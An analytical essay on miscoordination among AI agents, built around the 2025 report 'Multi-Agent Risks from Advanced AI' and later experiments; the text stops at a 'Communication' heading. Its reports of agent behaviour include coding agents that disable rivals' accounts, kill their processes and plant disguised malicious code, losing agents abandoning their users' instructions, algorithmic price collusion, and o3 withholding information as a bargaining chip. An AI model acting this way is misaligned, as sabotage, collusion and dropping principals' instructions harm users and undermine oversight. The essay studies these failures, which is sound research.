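# Miscoordination in the Report "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" (Hammond et al., 2025)

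## What the report means by miscoordination

Miscoordination occurs when agents that share a goal fail to act together to achieve it. In AI safety, these are AI agents, systems that pursue a task with some independence, for instance by writing and running code or booking appointments. They increasingly encounter other AI agents as they work. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) treats miscoordination as one of three basic ways in which groups of AI agents can fail, along with conflict and collusion.

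The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds and carries out research on cooperation involving AI, published "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" in February 2025 as its first technical report. It has 44 authors from universities, companies and non-profit groups, not all of whom endorse every claim. Jakob Foerster, a researcher at the University of Oxford and Meta AI, led the section on miscoordination. The report was written because developers examine AI systems one at a time, although those systems will soon interact in large numbers. In its 19 February announcement, *New Report*, the foundation offered the report's classification of risks as a basis for further research and for policy.

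Besides the three failures, the report lists seven risk factors, mechanisms that can lead to any of the failures largely regardless of the agents' goals: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. An information asymmetry, for example, exists when one agent knows something relevant that another does not. It can hinder two agents on the same team or cause a negotiation between rivals to fail.

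### Two questions, three failures

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk on a draft of the report, Hammond (2023) based the classification on two questions. The first is whether we want the agents to cooperate at all. If we do, the second is what kind of game they are playing. In game theory, a game is a situation in which each party's result depends on what the others do.

When we want agents to cooperate, the type of failure depends on how far their interests agree. If all the agents rank the possible outcomes identically (a common-interest setting), cooperation can fail only through miscoordination. If their interests partly agree and partly differ (a mixed-motive setting), the failure is conflict. If their interests are completely opposed, so that whatever one gains another must lose, the group as a whole has nothing to gain by cooperating, and the report names no failure for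 that case. Hammond added in the talk that smaller groups within such a population can still cooperate.

The report uses "conflict" more broadly than usual, to cover every outcome in a mixed-motive setting that falls short of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. This includes war and lawsuits, but also overfishing by people who bear each other no ill will. One of the report's examples is GovSim, a test in which Piatti and colleagues had language models share a fishing lake, a pasture and a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models prevented the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

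Collusion is the failure in which agents cooperate when we do not want them to. The standard case is a market. Hammond and colleagues cite Assad and colleagues, who found that German petrol stations' profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two sellers after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. On this definition, even two agents with exactly the same goal collude if they work together towards something their overseers did not want. The same pair, with the same goal, may therefore miscoordinate in one setting and collude in another, depending on whether people wanted them to work together.

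### The definition

Hammond and colleagues define miscoordination as the case in which agents, despite "a mutual and clear objective", cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. For an objective to be mutual, the agents must have identical preferences over outcomes, not just symmetric ones. If two agents both want a prize that only one can win, their preferences are symmetric, because swapping their names changes nothing, but agent A prefers that A wins and agent B prefers that B wins. If the prize instead goes to both as a team or to neither, both agents rank the outcomes the same way. Only this second case is a common-interest setting.

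The report does not explain what it means by "clear". The word presumably excludes agents that receive the same vague instruction and act on different interpretations of it, since those agents do not share a goal.

Identical preferences also make miscoordination measurable. If u(a) is the payoff that every agent receives when the group takes the joint action a (one choice by each agent), then the best possible payoff is u* = max u(a), and the extent of miscoordination is the shortfall u* − u(a). If the agents choose at random, the expected payoff replaces u(a). Groups with mixed motives have no single best payoff to measure against, because the best outcome for one member may not be best for another.

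Measured this way, miscoordination comes in degrees, and agents who agree on a plan can still miscoordinate if that plan is only the second best. A shortfall can also result from one team member's incompetence, which the report discusses separately under risk factors. To isolate miscoordination in practice, an experimenter needs some idea of what the same agents could have achieved under a single controller.

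### The driving game

The report's simplest example is traffic. Driving on the left and driving on the right are equally safe if everyone uses the same side, but it is dangerous if some drivers use one side and some the other. Each is a convention, one of several equally good ways of acting that works only if everyone follows the same one.

In a simple example, two drivers each choose left or right without seeing the other's choice. Both receive 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. If each flips a fair coin, they match half the time, so the expected payoff is 0.5, which is 0.5 below the optimum of 1. Neither driver can improve this alone, because always choosing left still yields 0.5 when the other driver flips a coin.

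Miscoordination becomes more likely with more drivers, even if they are all competent and want the same outcome. Suppose n drivers each flip a coin to choose a side, and they succeed only if all of them match. The chance that they all choose left is 1/2^n, and the chance that they all choose right is the same, so they succeed with probability 1/2^(n−1). Three drivers succeed a quarter of the time, five about 6% of the time, and ten about once in 500 attempts.

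The drivers can solve this problem with a single message. If one driver announces "left", the others choose left, and the payoff is 1 whether there are two drivers or ten. The message works because the announcer cannot gain by lying and the others cannot gain by ignoring it. The drivers must still know who is to speak, because if they all announce at once, they face the original problem again. Hammond and colleagues give this argument in general form, and it fits their expectation that miscoordination will tend to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating. Miscoordination can still occur when agents hold different conventions and have no chance to communicate, as in their experiment with language models making way for an ambulance.

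### How alike the goals must be

People rarely have identical preferences. Players on one team all want to win, but each may also want to score the winning goal. A developer, however, can give two software agents exactly the same objective. According to the report, common-interest settings are therefore likely to arise mainly where one principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) assigns several agents to one job. The principal might do this because parts of the job must happen in different places at once, because the whole is too complex for one agent, or because a spare agent can take over if another breaks down.

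But the report does not keep to the strict definition. It introduces miscoordination as a failure among agents with "(approximately)" the same objectives. It includes the case of two self-driving cars on the same road, on the grounds that a collision would harm each car far more than a risky overtaking manoeuvre could benefit it. Its discussion of information asymmetries also refers to avoiding "miscoordination in mixed-motive settings", which is a contradiction in terms under the strict definition.

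Suppose one driver in the driving game slightly prefers the left and the other slightly prefers the right. Each driver gets a payoff of 1 if both choose the side that driver prefers, b if both choose the other side, and still 0 if they choose different sides. With b = 1, this is the original game. With b = 0.9, the drivers no longer rank the outcomes identically, so on the strict reading a mismatch now counts as conflict rather than miscoordination.

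The game still has an equilibrium in which both drivers choose at random, each with odds that leave the other indifferent between the two sides. They then match with probability 2b/(1+b)². For b = 0.9 that is 49.9%, against 50% in the original, so the two games seem to fail in much the same way. For b = 0.1 it is only 16.5%, because each driver usually holds out for their preferred side. An announcement still helps, since following it beats a crash for any b above zero. But both drivers want to be the one who announces, and the smaller b is, the more each loses by giving way.

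The strict reading gives a clear boundary and a sound argument. Where no agent can gain from another's loss, no agent has a reason to lie, hold out or sabotage, so any shortfall must come from what the agents do not know or cannot do. But this reading excludes the self-driving cars, along with almost every encounter between agents that serve different people. The loose reading includes these cases and groups together failures that come about in the same way. However, the report sets no threshold for "approximately", and once preferences diverge there is no longer one optimum from which to measure the shortfall. The reassuring argument about announcements also weakens as the differences grow relative to the loss from a mismatch. The strict reading seems better for classifying failures, with the loose one as a tolerable approximation when b is close to 1.

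An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lies well beyond that range. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had three copies of the same model work on a shared codebase. Each had to port a Python program to a different target language from the others, and none knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours the agents came to treat one another as saboteurs and retaliated. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

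Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of theirs, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the languages, and the losers dropped their users' instructions and handed the codebase to the winner.

Accounts differ on how far apart these goals were. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls them "slightly different", while Anthropic calls them contradictory. The instructions differed in little more than the name of a language, but only one migration could prevail, so the agents were rivals. Their interests were not completely opposed, because all three could lose. One agent noted this risk in its reasoning, describing an endless war of redeployments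 that would leave the system unusable. The setting was therefore mixed-motive, and the sabotage was conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense. Announcing "Rust" could not coordinate these agents the way announcing "left" coordinates the drivers, because two of the three would fail at their task by going along with it.

Anthropic's work also includes a case that counts as miscoordination on any reading of the term, because the agents shared a single goal. Groups of up to 80 agents were building a fantasy game together, and the older models opened hundreds of conflicting code changes and then abandoned them.

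The setting in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) is harder to classify. Each agent serves a different user, and all of them draw on one scarce resource. In one environment, four users each want a software fix merged before a release deadline, but there is only time for some of the fixes. A single agent serving all four users achieved 92% of the value of the best feasible plan with the model Opus 5 and 93% with Sonnet 5. Teams with one agent per user, which could send each other comments, achieved 81% and 78%. *Worse Together* calls this a coordination failure. On the strict reading it would be conflict, if anything, because the users have separate goals and no built-in common one. Even that is uncertain, because the score adds up value across users. A team that merges a minor fix ahead of an important one scores badly, but the outcome may still be on the Pareto frontier,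 since swapping the two fixes would leave the owner of the minor one worse off.

The remedy, though, looked like the one for the driving game. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent the release manager's order of priority and had a lead agent remove the last fix from the queue, and the teams rose to 97%. With Opus 5, stating the order worked about as well without a lead agent. The agent whose fix came last had a reason to resist, but the plan mostly went through anyway. Anthropic's agents also had incompatible instructions, but they fought. An AI agent's effective goal therefore depends on its training and the rest of its instructions as well as on who its user is. Agents' goals are not in doubt in this way when one principal gives them all the same goal, and much of the research on cooperation between AI systems deals only with such cases.

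## How agents with the same goal fail to act together

Agents typically share a goal because one principal has split a job among them. Hammond and colleagues describe three ways such agents can still fail. The agents may use incompatible strategies, be unable to learn whose action caused a result, or have too little contact to settle on a plan.

### Incompatible strategies

Two agents with the same goal can each perform well alone and still fail as a pair. The reason is easiest to see by comparison with a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In both kinds of game, an equilibrium is a pair of strategies, x* and y*, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Let u(x, y) be the first player's payoff.

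In a two-player zero-sum game with equilibrium (x*, y*), y* is the second player's best reply to x*, so it is also the worst reply for the first player. Playing x* therefore guarantees the first player at least the equilibrium payoff, since u(x*, y) ≥ u(x*, y*) for every strategy y, where u is the first player's payoff. For example, someone who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. Hammond and colleagues point out that a developer can therefore build a strong agent for such a game without considering who its opponents will be.

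In a common-interest game, what is best for the second player is also best for the first, so the inequality reverses: u(x*, y) ≤ u(x*, y*). An agent that plays x* now gets at most the equilibrium payoff, and it gets that much only if its partner plays a compatible strategy. In the driving game, "always left" is one player's part of an optimal equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee a good payoff because the other driver may choose right.

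Most jobs involve more than one arbitrary choice. If a job contains ten situations, each with two equally good ways of acting, there are 2^10 = 1,024 complete conventions. Two agents that each chose one independently and at random would agree on all ten situations about once in a thousand pairings. The problem gets worse when agents see different parts of their surroundings. An agent may then have to infer what its partner has seen from what the partner does, and they can also disagree about what an action means.

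### Credit assignment

Agents that train together can learn a common convention, but this is harder because the other agents are learning too. When the team succeeds or fails, an agent may be unable to tell whose action was responsible, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

Suppose each of n agents makes a choice that adds either 1 or 0 to a reward they all receive, and each is still trying both choices at random. An agent sees only the total. Its better choice raises the total by 1, but the other agents' choices make the total vary with a standard deviation of √(n−1)/2, which is 0.5 in a team of two and 5 in a team of 101. The number of trials an agent needs to detect its own effect grows with the square of the standard deviation, so an agent in the larger team needs about 100 times as many.

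Unlike the agents in that example, the drivers in the driving game don't make separate contributions. If one driver chooses left and the other right, either could have avoided the mismatch by changing sides. If both change sides, they mismatch again, and two drivers with the same simple learning rule can repeat this indefinitely. What each driver learned from the last round is out of date because the other driver was learning too.

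People who debug teams of language models face a similar problem. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for such teams, found that faulty runs often finish without an error signal. When several language models judged the same failures, they disagreed about the detailed causes.

### Limited interactions

Agents sometimes have little or no shared history to learn from, especially if different developers trained them, so they need another source of common information. Hammond and colleagues name communication and correlation devices, which are signals that all the agents can observe and act on. For example, if both drivers can see a coin toss and take heads to mean left and tails to mean right, their expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 1 even though they exchange no messages.

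Even agents that communicate well may have to decide in a split second, or may find that messages use too many resources. If two cars travelling at 100 kilometres per hour take two seconds to exchange and interpret messages, each covers about 56 metres before they agree on anything. Agents in these situations must coordinate zero-shot, which means working with an independently developed partner at the first meeting, without prior communication or joint training.

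Careful reasoning doesn't help two drivers agree on whether to keep left or right if the payoffs are all they know, because every argument for left is an equally good argument for right. They need another fact that both can rely on, such as which country they are in.

### The ambulance experiment

To demonstrate the failure, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on specialised examples. One copy learned the US practice of moving right for emergency vehicles, and the other learned an Indian rule of moving left. GPT-4 wrote the examples, and people then reviewed them.

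In each of 40 simulations, an ambulance approached two drivers from behind on a two-lane road. GPT-4 Vision, a model that can interpret images, described the scene to both drivers. Each driver then chose an action, such as moving to the right lane or keeping its speed. A run counted as a failure if conflicting moves blocked the ambulance.

The specialised pair failed in 31 of the 40 runs (77.5%), while ordinary GPT-3.5 models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40 (5%). In the simple driving game, drivers who pick a side at random clash half the time, so the specialised pair did worse than chance, as one would expect of drivers with firm and opposite habits.

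The gap is far too large to be chance, but the experimenters caused it by training the two driver models on opposite rules and putting them on the same road with no way to signal which rule they followed. The experiment shows that this failure is possible, but it doesn't estimate how often independently developed cars would follow opposite rules.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of conflicting rules, because the ordinary models had neither. Runs with two US-trained models, or two India-trained ones, would have separated them, but the report gives no results for such pairs. The drivers may not have shared a goal in any strong sense, since they were trained on traffic rules and were not rewarded for getting the ambulance through.

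Hammond and colleagues call the experiment simple and warn that it may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the 77.5% figure is mainly of historical interest.

### Links to the risk factors

The report's overview of its case studies lists the ambulance experiment under miscoordination, information asymmetries and selection pressures. The information asymmetry is that each driver had learned its own rule and had no information about the other's. "Selection pressures", the report's term for the ways training and users' choices shape an agent's behaviour, presumably refers here to the fine-tuning.

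Hammond and colleagues attribute information asymmetries within a team to limits on communication. Agents may have more to tell each other than a message can hold, or may have to act before the message is complete. As AI systems become more capable, Hammond and colleagues expect deliberate secrecy to become the greater obstacle. Agents with identical goals have no motive to keep secrets from each other, so if that prediction is right, information asymmetries should increasingly lead to conflict rather than miscoordination.

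The report also links miscoordination to distributional shift, which occurs when an agent meets conditions unlike those it was trained in. Other agents can cause this shift by changing their behaviour. It can disrupt a team with a common goal, but Hammond and colleagues worry more about mixed-motive settings. Agents that share a language might easily agree on an arbitrary convention, whereas negotiators also depend on their beliefs about what the other side will accept.

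The report mentions only in a footnote that security failures can lead to miscoordination, and doesn't explain how. The Byzantine generals problem, which Leslie Lamport and colleagues published in 1982, shows one way this can happen. Loyal generals must agree on a plan by exchanging messages, while traitors among them send different messages to different generals. If the messages are unsigned, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal. Among three generals, one traitor can prevent agreement, even though the other two want the same thing and can communicate freely.

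A reader might add chains of delegation to these links, although the report does not. It warns that goals can become distorted as one agent passes instructions to the next, and one of its experiments suggests how fast content can decay. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, and its accuracy on factual questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

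That experiment measured facts rather than goals. Under a strict definition of miscoordination, agents that act on different versions of an instruction also don't qualify, because their goals differ. The principal who wrote the original instruction would probably see little difference between this and miscoordination.

### Recorded failures in teams of language models

The report's mechanisms come largely from game theory and research on simpler learning agents. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) instead studied how teams of language models behaved. They collected 1,642 traces, or step-by-step records of a team's messages and actions, from seven software frameworks for running such teams. Most of these teams fit the report's main case, since one user sets a task and the agents divide it among roles such as programmer and tester.

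Human experts developed a list of 14 failure modes from 150 of the traces. Their labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model then labeled the larger collection. AI judges disagreed with one another in *MAESTRO*, so the exact percentages warrant some caution.

Cemri and colleagues attributed 44.2% of the failures to system design, 32.3% to "inter-agent misalignment" and 23.5% to poor verification of the work. Only some of the six modes in the misalignment category fit the report's definition of miscoordination.

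| Failure mode | Share of all failures | Miscoordination on the report's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Action does not match the agent's own reasoning | 13.2% | No, this is one agent's error |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% | Only if the agents lead one another astray |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Yes, if a teammate could have answered |
| Restarting the conversation without reason | 2.2% | Only if this loses what a teammate contributed |
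| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | Yes |
| Withholding information | 0.85% | Yes |

Agents with the same goal can fail because one of them doesn't share a single piece of information. In one trace, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent found in the documentation that the username should be a phone number, but didn't pass this on, and the login failed.

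Failing to ask, ignoring input and withholding information together make up just under 10% of all failures. Adding the two doubtful modes, drift and restarts, brings the figure to about 19%. Some failures in the other categories may also count as miscoordination. A missing check does if each agent left the checking to another, but not if a tester looked at the work and missed the error. Much of the system-design category consists of agents that repeat steps, disobey the task's instructions or don't recognize when to stop, and a single agent working alone could fail in all of these ways.

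*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly finds that many failures of such teams involve agents "failing incompetently" because they are unreliable, and contrasts these agents with ones that competently pursue their own goals. The mismatched drivers fit neither description because both are competent and neither has a private goal.

A closer reading of the same traces also suggests that the misalignment label is too broad. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) looked for cases where one agent failed to consider what another knew or intended. They set aside 258 of the 423 traces with the label because the supposed partner only ran code. In a separately drawn set of 242 traces, they found only 39 clear cases. In one, a coding agent wrote a clock time into a scheduling field that accepts only whole hours from 0 to 23, and the testing agent tested the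 schedule without checking the format.

Those 39 cases are an undercount of miscoordination, because Ishfaq and Melo rejected any trace from which they could not construct a test question with a clear answer. The sample is also skewed towards one framework, MetaGPT, which produced 217 of the 242 traces.

The recorded failures match the report's three mechanisms only loosely. These agents could send each other messages, and a designer had usually assigned their roles in advance, so they had less need to guess at a convention than the drivers did. Many of their coordination failures came from communicating poorly. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) review 27 papers on the failures of language-model agents. They find the underlying problems familiar from decades of research on multi-agent systems, but think the problems now arise in a new way, because developers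 describe roles in everyday language and leave the rules of communication implicit.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, object that lists of failure modes don't tell a developer which team designs produce which failures. To link designs to failures, they ran one model, Opus 4.6, in five arrangements on 100 prediction-market questions. Three of their five predictions about the pattern of errors held up, but no difference between any two arrangements remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. It is therefore still largely unknown which designs produce which failures.

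More recent evidence suggests that communication itself can cause failures. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, classified 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds, on tasks that included medical questions, coding and finance. The agents more often failed to correct an error or settled on the wrong answer together than made isolated mistakes in the first round. Many failures emerged only after the agents had seen one another's responses. In some runs, the group suppressed a correct answer held by a minority.

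Such a suppressed answer is strong evidence of miscoordination, since it shows that the team could have done better with the answers its members already had. It is less clear how much harm discussion does to teams overall, because Pitre and colleagues built their classification from failed runs, which leave out the cases where exchanging answers saved a team from a mistake.

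## Whether more capable agents will still miscoordinate

Many of the failures described so far come from models that developers have since replaced. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that miscoordination should become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, although it might still pose risks in the near term.

### The case that capability will help

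Agents with identical preferences have no reason to deceive one another, so their failures to coordinate must come from ignorance or lack of skill. One agent may not know what its partner has seen, may explain its plan badly, or may guess wrongly what the partner will do next. General progress in AI should reduce all of these problems. Hammond and colleagues add that many systems share a base model, which may make it easier for them to reason about one another.

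There is a simple mathematical reason to expect more capable agents to coordinate better. If agents with one goal become able to send messages at no loss to themselves, their best possible payoff u* cannot fall, because they can always ignore the messages and act as before. Agents with different goals have no such guarantee. For example, two rivals who both become able to make binding threats may both end up worse off. Hammond and colleagues draw the same contrast in a footnote, saying that greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse because the agents' objectives are in tension with the outcome people want.

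But the guarantee applies only to the best payoff the team could reach, and a team may do much worse than that. Hammond and colleagues also expect some obstacles to remain besides a lack of time to talk. Agents may have to keep information private, and in an unfamiliar setting they may not realise that they need to coordinate.

Hammond and colleagues separately predict that AI agents will meet more often. They expect publicity and technical progress to keep driving adoption, and they think agents that can act and adapt on their own will have a competitive advantage over systems that wait for a human. Because software is cheap to copy, a developer can also spread the cost of training one model over millions of instances. More encounters can mean more failures even if each encounter is less likely to go wrong. If the failure rate drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 while the number of encounters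 grows a hundredfold, the number of failures still rises tenfold.

### Teams of a thousand agents

Recent work on formal proofs is good evidence that large teams can coordinate. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of that Anthropic model took 28.7 hours to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's first such proof, published in September 2026, had taken dozens of agents 11 days. The larger team used a third as many output tokens (the units of text a model produces), and its proof was a seventh as long.

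The organisers gave the team a lot of structure. They supplied 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with 47 lemmas from the earlier proof and a one-sentence sketch of the approach. One agent led the team and had instructions to divide the work among 999 helpers. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in a common database, and a grader checked the proofs they submitted. No researcher steered the work, but the lead received 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining. Each agent worked in an isolated computing environment without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline.

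This works like the announcement in the driving game, on a large scale and with the organisers choosing the announcer in advance. A thousand agents form 499,500 possible pairs, but only 999 of those pairs link a helper to the lead.

The earlier project shows how much the way agents are organised can matter. In its September account, Anthropic reported that several first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that kept a graph of which statements depended on which. The November team managed without Prove2Me, which suggests that better models need less specialised support. However, that team also started with lemmas from the finished proof, and Martin reports no run in which an older model used the same tools, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a better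 model from that of a better start.

Anthropic compared models more directly in its August 2026 study of multi-agent systems. In one test, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of agents running Mythos 5, the most capable model, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models only 17–36%.

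The results were less clear in the fantasy-game experiment. Newer models completed most of the code changes they proposed, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided clashes by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high completion rate with substantial work on shared files.

Similarity between agents can also be a handicap. Copies of one model may easily make the same choice, but some jobs require them to make different ones. In an early version of the same experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of the code the same name.

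### When sharing is free

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) argue in *More Capable, Less Cooperative* that greater intelligence alone won't solve coordination and that developers must design for it. Their test removes nearly every obstacle to cooperation. Ten copies of one language model play for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information divided among them at the start. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks without limit or cost, and a sender keeps its own copy. All the agents are told to cooperate and maximise the system's total revenue.

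The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents, each with two tasks, finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204, which Yadav and colleagues used as the optimum.

They then automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent every request and the agents only had to respond and submit. In the other, the system granted every request and the agents only had to ask and submit. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the optimum.

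| Model | Ordinary game | System sends all requests | System grants all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 did much worse in the ordinary game than o3-mini, its less capable relative. Across all eight models, Yadav and colleagues found no significant correlation between scores in this game and general capability, measured by ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking (r = 0.16, p = 0.71). But eight models are too few to show that capability makes no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the correlation could be strong in either direction. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

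In the automated versions, o3 reached 95% of the optimum when the system granted its requests, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. It reached only 15% when the system made the requests, so its main problem was sending information to others. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It usually sent what others needed but was poor at requesting information or submitting tasks.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that several capable models actively withheld information. The evidence is weaker for o3-mini than for o3. Automatic requests should make the game easier, but o3-mini's performance fell from 50% to 17% with them. In the ordinary game, it had truthfully answered about 95% of requests. The automated system asks for every missing piece in every round, so o3-mini may have struggled to handle so many requests rather than deliberately withheld information.

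For o3, the model's private reasoning supports the stronger reading. Yadav and colleagues found explicit talk of withholding or bargaining in 39% of o3's recorded thoughts, and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one thought, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game has no market. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning may rationalise a choice rather than cause it, but here it matches what o3 did.

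### The Cat and Dog game

Agents that cannot talk have to reason about each other to coordinate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested how well language models do this in small cooperative games. Its co-author Jakob Foerster led the section on miscoordination in "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI".

In their Cat and Dog game, two players, Alice and Bob, share every reward. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from Bob. She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice affects the reward. She can also remove the wall, which reduces the reward by 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. If the game continues, Bob either guesses the animal, for a reward of 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess, for a reward of 0.5.

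If Alice removes the wall, Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly, so the pair is sure of 10 − 5 = 5. The light can earn the full 10, but only if both players give it the same meaning. Suppose they do so with probability p and Bob always guesses. The expected reward is then

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

which exceeds 5 only if p is above 75%. "On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good conventions, so two strangers who each pick one at random match half the time and earn 0 on average. The light is even less attractive if Bob sometimes declines to guess. If he does so one time in five, p must be above about 81%.

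When Hayler and colleagues paired different models, the pairs scored well below the guaranteed 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, took "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, took it to mean dog. Gemini 3 Pro had noted in its reasoning that the choice was arbitrary, but it still gambled.

Without the light, the players' best option would be to remove the wall and earn 5. The light raises the best possible payoff to 10, yet many pairs would have done better without it. An extra means of communication can therefore hurt agents with a common goal if they overestimate how well their partner will understand it.

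Gemini 3 Pro coordinated well with itself because it used the same convention consistently. To test whether other models could do the same, Hayler and colleagues told them that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. Relying on a shared convention would have made sense if both copies had one, but GPT-5.2 nearly always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw, so Bob could learn almost nothing from the light. A common base model evidently doesn't guarantee that two agents can predict each other.

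More capable models did not reliably do better. The small model Qwen3-14B found the safe policy, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often at higher reasoning effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues also paired GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast with copies of themselves in nine games, and report high failure rates in seven. That count overstates how badly the models did, because Hayler and colleagues judged the rates against an expectation of almost no failures in such simple games. One of the seven is a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, in which the safe choice yields 50 in total and perfect signalling yields 100. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 and fell below the safe total in 4% of games, while GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 and fell below it in 16%. The models usually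 settled on a convention after a few rounds together.

Results are also more encouraging in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Hayler and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Ramesh and colleagues in which different language models played together and stronger models scored higher. The strongest averaged about 15 points out of 25, while experienced human players score 20 or more.

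### What would settle the disagreement

Whether more capable agents will still miscoordinate depends largely on whether general capability improves coordination. It seems to when agents can pool information by talking, as in Anthropic's test with groups of four. The evidence is mixed when they must choose a convention without talking. A better test would run several generations of each developer's models on the same shared-goal tasks, with the same tools, and compare each team with a single agent that has all the information. If teams steadily catch up with the single agent, Hammond and colleagues are right. If single agents become nearly perfect while teams stop improving, the case for deliberate design is much stronger. For large projects, it would help to repeat the Fermat experiment with an older model, and with the newer model but without a lead or shared database.

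It is also unclear whether agents pursue a common goal just because someone tells them to. In Yadav and colleagues' game, each agent has its own revenue, which depends only on the tasks it submits. Sending information raises the group's revenue but not the sender's. If o3 in effect cared about its own revenue, the agents did not share a goal, and withholding information was closer to conflict than to miscoordination in the strict sense. Hammond and colleagues think greater capability may worsen conflict.

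That reading would protect their prediction but make it less useful, because a principal could no longer create a common-interest setting by instruction alone. Researchers could test it by paying all revenue into a single account and showing no individual totals. If o3 then shared freely, it had probably been pursuing its own revenue. If it still withheld information, it would be more likely that it had misunderstood the game. Yadav and colleagues found that a small payment for sharing raised o3's output, which fits the first explanation, but the payment may also have made the task clearer to the agents.

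How much miscoordination matters in practice depends on how often agents meet without a way to talk or a common developer. Many new products give agents a channel for communication. Paliskara and colleagues mention Slack Code, which brings agents such as Claude, Devin and GitHub Copilot into the same team channels. Cars from different companies have less opportunity to negotiate. Even a common developer may not be enough. Hayler and colleagues describe a 2024 video of two Waymo cars hesitating at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Such caution works well with assertive human drivers but can cause deadlock between two equally cautious machines.

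Operators could settle this by recording how often their agents meet others, whether the agents can exchange messages, who developed each agent, and how each encounter ends. Rare encounters could account for most of the harm. If 1% of encounters allowed no communication and a fifth of those failed, while only 1 in 1,000 of the rest failed, that 1% would produce about two-thirds of all failures. Better conversation between agents would not prevent those failures.

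## The remedies the report proposes and how well they work

Hammond and colleagues recommend research on communication, on norms and conventions, and on agents' ability to model one another. They see coordination mainly as a problem of sharing information, which they expect advanced AI to do very well, so they prioritize settings where agents can't share freely. Later experiments suggest that agents that can talk freely also need a lot of help coordinating.

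### Communication

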